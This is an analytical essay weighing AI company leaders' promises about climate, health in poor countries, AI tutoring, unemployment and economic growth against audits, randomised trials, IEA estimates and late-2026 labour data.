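Sam Altman made promises about climate and schooling in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of September 2024. Capital Brief quotes his prediction that "astounding triumphs", including "fixing the climate", will "eventually become commonplace". He doesn't define "fixing" or set a deadline, so nothing could prove him wrong. His promise about schools is more concrete. *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he writes that "our children will have virtual tutors" for any subject, in any language and at whatever pace they need. He bases his confidence on the recent progress of deep learning,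 the method behind today's AI. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes him as writing that it works "and we will solve the remaining problems".

When technology companies quantify the climate promise, they most often say that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Dario Amodei has made the most detailed forecasts about poverty.

### How to calculate emissions that never happened

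A company that claims its product saves emissions is comparing the real world with an imaginary one that lacks the product. The usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

emissions avoided = baseline emissions × share of users who adopt the product × saving per use

Take software that plans delivery routes. If a country's trucks emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, half of them adopt the software and each then burns 10% less fuel, the software avoids 5 million tonnes a year. All three inputs are easy to get wrong:

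- *Baseline.* If a fifth of the trucks were going to switch to clean electricity anyway, the baseline is 80 million tonnes.
- *Adoption.* Half of all trucks is a guess about the future. Perhaps only a quarter will use the software.
- *Saving per use.* The 10% probably comes from a pilot with keen drivers. In ordinary use it might be 4%, partly because cheaper deliveries lead people to order more of them.

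With these changes the software avoids 0.8 million tonnes, less than a sixth of the original claim.

Google's 2025 Environmental Report illustrates a baseline problem. The company estimated that its Solar API, which maps how much power rooftop panels could produce, would "help enable partners" to cut emissions by six million tonnes. Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026) points out that this is the total saving from the solar installations, and many of those households would presumably have bought panels without the map. If the tool caused one installation in 20, its share would be 0.3 million tonnes. Google's wording does not claim sole credit, but most readers will remember the six million tonnes.

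Some savings are much easier to establish. In 2016 DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. Engineers could measure the baseline directly by switching the system off and watching consumption rise again.

### What the 2026 audit found

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) examined 154 statements that AI will benefit the climate overall. He took them from prominent documents, including Google's and Microsoft's sustainability reports and a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. For each statement, he recorded what kind of AI it referred to and what evidence it offered. Environmental groups that campaign against the rapid expansion of data centres commissioned the work.

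Only 26% of the statements cited a published academic paper, and 36% cited no evidence. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), a press release from one of the groups, says 74% of the claims are "unproven", but that is the share that cited no academic paper. DeepMind's cooling result would have been just as real without a paper, and a published paper can rest on bad assumptions about adoption. The figure shows how poorly companies document their claims, but not how many of the claims are false.

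The popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% comes from weak sources. Particle.news' *New Report Calls Big Tech's AI Climate Claims Greenwashing* traces it to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG and a report commissioned by Google, which relied on consultants' experience.

Joshi's most important finding is that most of the claimed benefits come from what he calls traditional AI, smaller systems that do things like forecast the wind. Generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, accounts for most of the growth in data centres. He found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had produced a "material, verifiable, and substantial" cut in emissions. He looked only at published claims, so he could have missed one, but companies would have good reason to publicise it. Grid operators can get better wind forecasts without new data centres for chatbots. Defenders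 of generative AI can answer that it helps engineers write forecasting software and may help them invent better batteries. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured the effect on emissions.

### Savings against electricity use

The industry's best reply to Joshi is an IEA estimate published in April 2025. The agency calculated that existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or roughly 5% of energy emissions, if they spread widely. It expected the electricity used by data centres to cause about 300 million tonnes that year in its main scenario, and about 500 million if the industry grew very fast. On these figures, AI could prevent several times the emissions that data centres cause.

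The saving is a potential, however, and the electricity use is already happening. The IEA itself warned that nothing currently ensures widespread adoption. If the baseline, the adoption rate and the saving per use each turned out to be half what it assumed, the total would fall to an eighth, or 175 million tonnes, which is less than data centres would emit even in the main scenario. (Those emissions also include data centres' other work, such as storing email and streaming video, so AI's own break-even point is lower.)

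Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and the International Energy Agency expected them to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. AI data centres were estimated to have 30 gigawatts available in 2026, which would supply about 260 terawatt-hours a year if used at full capacity all year.

Even if the IEA's optimistic scenario came true, about 95% of energy emissions would remain, so today's AI applications cannot fix the climate. Altman presumably has in mind inventions that the IEA's estimate leaves out, such as cheap fusion power. But an invention cuts emissions only when people build it in place of something dirtier, and power stations and steelworks last for decades. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air are even further behind.

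### Can health spread faster than wealth?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei was more cautious about poverty than about disease. He was less confident that AI could address inequality and growth than that it could invent new technologies, because economies depend so much on human constraints, particularly corruption and weak institutions. He thought perhaps half of the health benefits from powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. For growth he offered only a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology.

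He is right that health can improve faster than income. Income per person in Bangladesh is about $2,600 a year, but life expectancy is about 75, roughly what it was in the United States in the mid-1980s. Vaccines and cheap antibiotics work even in countries without reliable courts or electricity.

His timetable is harder to defend. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were getting them. Treatment took about 20 years to reach half of all people living with HIV worldwide, although this was partly because doctors at first reserved the drugs for sicker patients. Wider access depended on generic manufacturers, who cut the price from over $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars and later below $100, and on foreign donors, who paid much of the bill.

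A newer HIV drug gives Amodei better support. The United States approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents infection for six months, in June 2025, and the first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. Donors bought the early shipments, which were small, in the same year that the United States sharply cut its foreign aid. Delays this short are possible, but only if someone is willing to pay.

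Other technologies have spread at very different speeds. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. Amodei's example is the mobile phone, which spread through Africa without charity. Sub-Saharan Africa had about two mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and about 45 by 2010. Yet roughly 600 million people there still have no electricity, more than 140 years after the first public power stations opened. A phone company can put up a mast and sell prepaid credit, but an electricity network needs a utility that can collect bills and keep politicians from setting prices below cost. AI software, like phone service, can be sold without such a utility, but its users need power and a data connection.

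The growth scenario is far more ambitious than anything on record. Amodei put income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 per person, and said that 20% annual growth would bring it to China's level, now about $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. It would take just over 10 years if he meant growth per person, or about 12 if he meant growth of the whole economy, because the population is growing by around 2.5% a year. At 10% per person, the pace Amodei gives for the East Asian success stories, it would take about 20 years. Only 13 economies since 1950 have kept up even 7% growth for 25 years.

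Amodei suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat East Asia's record. This assumes that poor countries mainly lack good economic advice. Some probably do, but others have ignored the same advice for decades because the people who would lose from reform also run the government. He concedes that some governments may not want AI advisers, and that automation could hurt countries that have yet to industrialise, since many East Asian economies grew by selling goods made with cheap labour. His doubts are better supported than his dream scenario, and they also apply to health, because a clinic needs staff who turn up and a government that pays them.

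### A tutor for every child

Education researchers measure gains in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that one-to-one tutoring by a person typically adds about 0.3 SD but often costs several thousand dollars per student per year. An AI tutor that did nearly as well for a few dollars would be a major achievement.

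Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested this. In one, Google DeepMind and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, worked with 12 schools in Sierra Leone. They randomly chose 24 of 48 mathematics classes to spend half their lessons using Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot meant to ask more questions than it answers. Teachers prepared each lesson and led a discussion afterwards, and students worked in pairs on a shared device. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that after eight weeks, students in those classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others on a test written and marked by an outside firm. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

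Google and Fab AI equate the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra learning. That is large for eight weeks, but it implies that a typical student in a poor or middle-income country gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a whole year. The benefit went mostly to students who were already good at mathematics. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average and 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its analysis plan in advance and the outside firm that scored the tests didn't know which students had used Gemini.

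In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low followed struggling students in 18 middle schools for two years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to practise mathematics on Khan Academy, a free learning website that included an AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different software. The programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

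In his reply, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan focuses instead on 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part actively for a full year. That is a reasonable measure of the programme's effect on students who stay in it, but it doesn't show that the AI contributed. Khan had already told Chalkbeat that the AI tutor was a "non-event" for most students. The programme is still good value at about $15 per student per year, since a human tutor might produce four times the gain at 200 times the cost.

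In the third trial, students did worse when their course had an AI assistant. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their course websites. Compared with other sections of the same course, sections with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and recorded participation in online activities 0.90 standard deviations lower.

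The trial is better evidence that students ignored the assistant than that it hurt them. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If it harmed only them, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Asking a chatbot one-off questions surely can't lower grades that much. The assistant might have affected the other students indirectly, for instance if its official launch encouraged them to use outside chatbots for coursework. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences in how they taught and graded could also explain a lot of the gap.

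### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Effect | Use of the AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | +0.26 SD in eight weeks | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Ordinary lessons |
| Tennessee | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Typical student sent messages on a third of practice days | Remedial lessons, often with other software |
| Maryland | −0.37 SD in one term | About 15% of students ever used it | Same courses without the assistant |

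The amount of use seems to explain much of the difference. In Sierra Leone the teacher built the lesson around the AI, and two students sat in front of it together. In Tennessee students had to ask for help, and in Maryland they had to remember that the assistant existed. Researchers call low use the five-percent problem because, as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use educational software as its makers intend. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a partial exception in Arizona, where teachers chose the problems and half of 6,000 students solved at least two a week with an AI tutor. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less, though they may have been more motivated.

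The benefit also depends on what students would have without the AI tool. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, so an AI tutor adds more there than in a Tennessee classroom where students already have other practice software. The tools also differed. Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards answers instead of supplying them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on later exams taken without it, while students given a version limited to tutoring did not.

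A larger university trial supports the idea that teachers make the difference. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly chose which of the 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, would start at once and which would wait a term. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. Maryland's instructors could also choose the materials and the mode, but few changed the default. The instructors in the larger trial had volunteered, so having a teacher who wants to use the tool and builds it into the course may matter more than the tool's design.

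AI tutors can teach. In *StudentBench* (2026), they produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors among people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. Altman's promise, read literally, is already close to true for any child with a phone and a good internet connection. Whether most of those children will learn more depends on getting them to use the tutor, which he did not address.

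### Which promises can we check early?

A promise is easiest to check when its outcome can be measured and appears soon, and when a comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. The promises outside medicine differ greatly on all three.

| Promise | Outcome | Delay | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors improve learning | Scores on an independent test | Weeks to a year | Classes chosen at random to go without |
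| A particular AI tool cuts emissions | Metered fuel or electricity | Weeks to months | Similar sites, or the same site with the tool off |
| AI fixes the climate | Global emissions | Decades | None |
| New treatments reach poor countries | Share of patients treated, then deaths | Years | Districts that receive them later |
| AI makes poor countries rich | Income per person | A decade or more | Other countries, which differ in many ways |

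Promises about schooling hold up best, because a school district can test this year's AI tutor and have an answer before the next school year. A bad result also costs little compared with a failed drug trial. Because the models change quickly, developers can always reply that researchers tested an old one, but districts can respond by repeating the trial with each new version and keeping the same exam.

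Companies could check their claims about individual climate tools almost as quickly, because they already own the meters they need. For health in poor countries, the first sign will be how long a new drug takes to reach the poorest countries after a rich country approves it. The next will be the share of patients who get it. If new drugs were still reaching only a few per cent of patients three or four years after approval, as happened with HIV drugs, Amodei's goal of half the benefits within 5 to 10 years would become doubtful well before the deadline.

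Promises of economic growth are the hardest to check. Poor economies often speed up or slow down because of commodity prices, wars or debt, so a few good years would be little evidence that AI had helped. Sustained growth of 20% a year would be unmistakable, but an extra percentage point a year, which would still do a lot of good, could take decades to attribute to any cause.

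## How much can one company change jobs and growth?

The AI company leaders who promise rapid growth also warn that it could come with mass unemployment. In May 2025 Amodei described to Axios a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the government balances its budget and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant 20% unemployment, because about 40% of American adults already have no job. Most of them are retired, studying or looking after family, and the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work.

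The labour economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN that combining 10% economic growth with 20% unemployment would take a 30% jump in labour productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work. If unemployment rises from 4% to 20%, the number of people working falls by a sixth. For the economy to grow by 10% in the same year, each remaining worker would have to produce about 32% more. Amodei didn't say this would all happen in one year. If unemployment took five years to reach 20%, and the economy grew by 10% in each of them, productivity would have to rise by about 14% a year. Sojourner said it grew by 2% to 3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, when offices adopted computers.

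### Who decides each part

Anthropic wants to help bring about the first three parts of this future and prevent the fourth, but people outside the company make most of the decisions involved.

| Part of the scenario | What an AI developer can do | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer is cured | Build models that help researchers | Trials, approval and access to treatment |
| The economy grows 10% a year | Sell capable models cheaply | How fast other businesses reorganise and invest |
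| The budget is balanced | Pay its own taxes | Tax rates and public spending |
| 20% have no job | Design products that assist workers | Customers' hiring, rivals' products, benefits and interest rates |

An AI developer chooses what to build, when to release it, what to charge, what data to publish and how much money to give away. It does not control other influences on jobs and growth, such as interest rates. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) notes that investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its main rate to between 4.00% and 4.25% in December. Higher rates can reduce hiring, whatever AI companies do, because they make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand.

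Customers also largely decide whether AI assists or replaces workers, though this choice looks like the developer's best opportunity to influence jobs. An accounting firm that saves half its staff's time can take on twice as many clients or dismiss half the accountants, and it buys the same software either way. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, quotes Amodei as saying that "there may be some room to steer companies towards innovation" and away from cutting costs. Amodei also says that any competitive AI company will have to serve both aims to some extent.

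Even if a business that buys AI wants to keep all its staff, it needs enough work for them. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But people would keep their jobs only if the business's own customers bought about ten times as much, which might happen with software but won't with tax returns. A month later, Amodei was again warning of lasting job losses.

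### What happens if one company holds back

Suppose a developer stopped selling products that replace workers. Many of its customers would buy similar products elsewhere, so the total use of such products would fall by:

fall in use = m(1 − r)

Here m is the company's share of the market and r is the fraction of its lost sales that rivals take up. If the company has 30% of the market and rivals take up 90% of its lost sales, total AI use falls by 3% (0.3 × 0.1). If American businesses were giving AI systems 100 million hours of work a month, the company's systems would have been doing 30 million of those hours. Rivals would take over 27 million, and the other 3 million would go back to people or not get done.

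| Market share | Rivals take up half | Rivals take up 90% | Rivals take up everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| 60% | 30% | 6% | 0% |

Doubling the company's market share from 30% to 60% matters less than lowering the share of its lost business that rivals would take up from 90% to 50%. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) assumes that rivals would take up nearly everything, writing that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not". This assumption suits a company that wants to keep selling, but it is probably close to the truth for products that customers can easily swap. It is less true in the first few months after a firm slows down, when rivals may not have enough computers to serve all the new customers.

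The formula understates a company's influence in a few situations. A leader can set a norm that others follow. If the 30% firm held back and its rivals cut their own sales of such products by a tenth in response, the total fall would be about 10% instead of 3%. A company may also be so far ahead that nobody else can do the same work. For those tasks r is zero until somebody catches up, so a company with a six-month lead can delay job losses by about six months.

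The same arithmetic limits how much credit a company can take for good outcomes. If rivals would have supplied 90% of what it sold, it contributed only about a tenth of what its customers gained to growth. A company could still deserve full credit for a drug or invention that nobody else was close to finding. Unusual products are therefore better evidence of a company's influence than popular ones.

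### A developer's revenue and the whole economy

Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). At that rate, it would bring in about $46 billion a year. The US economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, about 700 times as much. Anthropic's target of up to $200 billion in 2028 would be about 0.6% of today's output. These comparisons overstate the company's share of the economy, because national output includes only the value a business adds to what it buys, and Anthropic spends heavily on computing.

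Revenue also understates what a new technology is worth to everyone else. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied new products and prices fell, so customers got most of the benefit.

Nordhaus measured profits beyond a normal return on investment, so it would be wrong to divide Anthropic's revenue by 2%. But if a developer one day earned $20 billion a year in such profits, and that were 2% of the value created, the total would be $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US output. If rivals would otherwise have provided 90% of that value, the company would have added $100 billion, still five times its profit.

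The 2% figure is an average for American business over half a century, and AI may be different. A company with a long lead could keep much more, while one in fierce competition with makers of similar models could keep less.

### Why growth estimates differ so much

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over by the average saving on that work:

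productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that businesses would find it profitable to use it for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by a little over 14% on average, productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade. After allowing for some extra investment, he expected total output to be about 1% higher by the end of the decade, or roughly 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year.

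His inputs came from studies of much weaker models, so they are surely too low now. If AI took over half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. With ordinary growth of around 2%, the total would be the fastest sustained American growth in decades, but less than half of Amodei's 10%. In 2023, Goldman Sachs, an investment bank that earns fees from technology companies, estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade after most businesses adopted it.

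Models of explosive growth assume instead that AI can do practically every task, so businesses can build more workers just as they build more machines. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and found it plausible that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. They have since co-founded a company that aims to automate all work.

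Suppose an AI worker, including its share of computers and robots, costs $50,000 to build and produces $100,000 worth of goods a year. If its owners reinvest a quarter of that, each AI worker pays for half of another one every year. If a fifth of them wear out each year, the AI workforce still grows by 30% a year and doubles in under three years. Output grows at the same pace as long as there is enough land, energy and raw materials. If the AI workers also do research that makes them cheaper or more productive, growth speeds up further.

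The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will remain necessary for some essential tasks. Suppose that making anything takes ten equal steps and that AI does nine of them for free. People can then all work on the tenth step and produce at most ten times as much. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the economy instead of drug development. Output growing at 10% a year would reach that limit in about 24 years, after which growth would depend on people getting better at the last step. If AI did that step too, the limit would disappear.

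Falling prices make the steps that still depend on people matter even more. When AI makes a product very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things that are still scarce, such as nursing or housing. Further improvements to the cheap product then add little to measured growth.

The assumption behind explosive growth, that machines can do everything, also threatens jobs. As long as some essential tasks still need people, wages can rise because those tasks become more valuable. Once machines can do everything, employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs. Anthropic's framework cites Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) for cases in which output doubles but wages collapse. Amodei's combination of rapid growth and mass unemployment is therefore consistent. A promise of 10% growth with plenty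 of well-paid jobs is harder to defend, because it requires a reason why people remain valuable or a way to share the income if they don't.

### How fast can organisations change?

Even if AI becomes able to do most tasks, it affects the economy only when organisations use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative, but they think the speed of "human and organizational change" will limit its effects more than the technology's abilities will. They were launching a research organisation to study these bottlenecks, so they benefit if people take the subject seriously.

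Kapoor and colleagues take a position between two groups and disagree with both. One believes that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's harshest critics. The other treats today's professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues would start from a bottleneck such as clinical trials and ask what could change, whereas others end the argument there.

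The history of electricity gives some support to the view that new technology can take decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get large productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s. Early adopters often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and does not use "normal" to mean unimportant.

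Supporters of faster forecasts could answer that AI will do much of the reorganising itself, or that new companies built around AI will replace slow old ones. Amodei says that teams of only a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. AI developers' own sales have also grown faster than even enthusiasts predicted. So electricity is probably too pessimistic a guide for software and other office work. But new companies still depend on other organisations that have to reorganise. A new hospital needs licences and staff however good its software is, and a new factory needs a power connection.

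Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. A result like this can go out of date within months, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Their argument about organisations doesn't depend on this result. If that argument is right, a developer that doubles its model's abilities may change growth less than a government that halves the time it takes to connect a factory to the grid.

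### What the late-2026 figures show

US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, far below 20%. The number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month for the rate to reach even 10% by May 2030, when Amodei's forecast period ends.

Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs, although economists had expected them to add 86,000. The unemployment rate still fell, partly because 178,000 people left the labour force. If all of them had stayed and looked for work without success, the rate would have been about 0.1 percentage points higher. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, warned against reading too much into one month. Job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, and he said most estimates suggest this is enough to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net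 immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI are rising quickly. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs, counts announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. According to its figures, cited in CFi.CN's Chinese news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times October's figure, and 142,393 in the first 11 months of the year, up 160% on the same period of 2025.

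AI's share of announced job cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because other cuts became rarer. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from 2025, when the government had announced huge reductions (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The 2026 AI cuts would have been only 12% of the 2025 total. They average about 13,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

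One company may also account for much of November's jump. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio-based maker of household goods, announced that it would use automation to help cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. In the same month, consumer products companies announced more cuts than any other industry, and Ohio had more than any other state. If the count includes the whole plan, it includes some jobs that will last for years. The company may never have to dismiss the people in those jobs if enough of them retire or leave.

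Employers can also get the reason for job cuts wrong, or choose the one that sounds best. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the data firm Lightcast advise that a plan for AI layoffs should name the work that AI changes. Outsiders can also judge a company's explanation by whether it does this. It is just as easy to underestimate AI's effect, because layoff counts leave out firms that use AI and quietly stop hiring graduates.

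Payroll records give better evidence about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They compared workers within the same firms, which rules out some other explanations, such as a bad year for the employer. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

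Productivity figures are even harder to interpret. Reuters reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. The yearly increase is a little above the average since the Second World War, and far below the 14% a year that Amodei's scenario would need over five years. AI may have contributed, but productivity also jumps when sales rise and firms put off hiring. The first estimate of the yearly increase, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower. That revision is about three times the extra yearly growth that Acemoglu expected from AI, so an effect as small as his would not be detectable in these figures for many years.

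Labour's share of income is the portion that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to owners as profit, interest or rent. It probably fell over the past year. Reuters reports that labour costs per unit of output were 1.8% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while consumer prices rose by 3.6% in the year to September, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This suggests that pay took a smaller part of businesses' sales. AI replacing workers would have this effect, but labour's share has mostly been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots, and economists also blame import competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies.

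These figures rule out mass unemployment caused by AI so far, but they can't show how much AI has slowed hiring. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times and track their workers' jobs and pay.

### Company programmes and public policy

AI companies already supply some useful information. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the occupations and tasks for which people use Claude. The company's researchers also set up a method for measuring Anthropic's "labor market impacts" before large effects appeared, so that nobody could choose the method to fit the results. OpenAI analyses how individuals, businesses and its own employees use its models, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. A usage log can show that a paralegal asked Claude to summarise contracts, but not whether the firm then hired fewer paralegals. A government can find that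 out by linking records of AI use to payroll and tax data. Anthropic accepts that its data "cannot tell the whole story" and supports mandatory reporting by all AI developers.

Companies can also fund research and training. In June 2025 Anthropic started its Economic Futures Program, which Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* describes as a response to Amodei's warnings about jobs. A year later, in the announcement that accompanied Amodei's policy essay, Anthropic promised $200 million for trials of public policies and $150 million for early-career fellowships. Fortune (2026) found few details about the $200 million at the time. Good trials could save far more than they cost if they kept governments from spending billions on programmes that don't work.

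The personal pledges are larger. Kahn reports that all of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company is matching. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charitable foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation committed $25 billion, at first to health and to protecting society against risks from AI, but set no deadline for spending it.

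Even these very large gifts are small compared with the cost of supporting people through mass unemployment. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 20% would put 27 million more people out of work. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost about $820 billion a year, so a gift of $100 billion would last about six weeks. The donors' wealth also consists mostly of shares in AI companies, so it would shrink if those companies failed.

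Amodei doesn't claim that giving would be enough. At a 2025 event, he said government would probably need to "step in" and might tax AI companies, according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025). Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, wanted to leave more of the adjustment to the private sector. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for better tracking of job losses, incentives for employers to keep workers, and long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently. Anthropic's framework, which Brookings calls the first from a leading AI developer, ties the proposals to the unemployment rate.

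| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, insurance against lower wages, training grants and tax credits for firms that retain workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for basic needs and rules to slow the replacement of workers |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly including a basic income, and new taxes |

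The evidence for the individual policies is uneven, as the framework acknowledges. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse one, did well in an American study but less well in Canada and Germany. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while short courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. The evidence is strongest for longer unemployment benefits as a response to a sudden shock. They helped families keep spending in the last two American recessions and did little to discourage people from looking for work. Investment accounts take many years to grow, so they can't help anyone who loses a job soon.

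Governments could make some cheap reforms without waiting for a crisis. Anthropic's earlier collection of policy ideas includes one from Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets. American businesses can deduct the cost of an AI system from their taxes at once, but they face limits on deducting training, and employees can receive only $5,250 a year in educational help tax-free. These rules push firms slightly towards buying software instead of training staff. Sharfuddin would remove both limits.

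Using unemployment as the main trigger is simple, but it could delay the response. The rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work, and it can fall in a month when employers cut jobs, as it did in November. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them. Amodei's 20% also falls in a gap between the second and third tiers, since American unemployment reached about 25% in the 1930s.

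Deciding whom to tax is harder. Amodei suggests taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. If AI developers keep only a small part of the value they create, as Nordhaus found for earlier innovators, a tax on them alone would miss most of the gains. Even Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 would cover only a quarter of that $820 billion. Most of the money would have to come from the customers and shareholders who profit from AI, through broad taxes on capital or consumption.

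The balanced budget in Amodei's scenario wouldn't happen automatically either. The federal government now collects about 17% of national output and runs a deficit of roughly $1.8 trillion. If the economy grew by 10% a year, the government kept collecting 17% of output, and no other spending grew, it would take about four years to close that deficit and pay for the new support. It would take longer if income moved from wages to profits, because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

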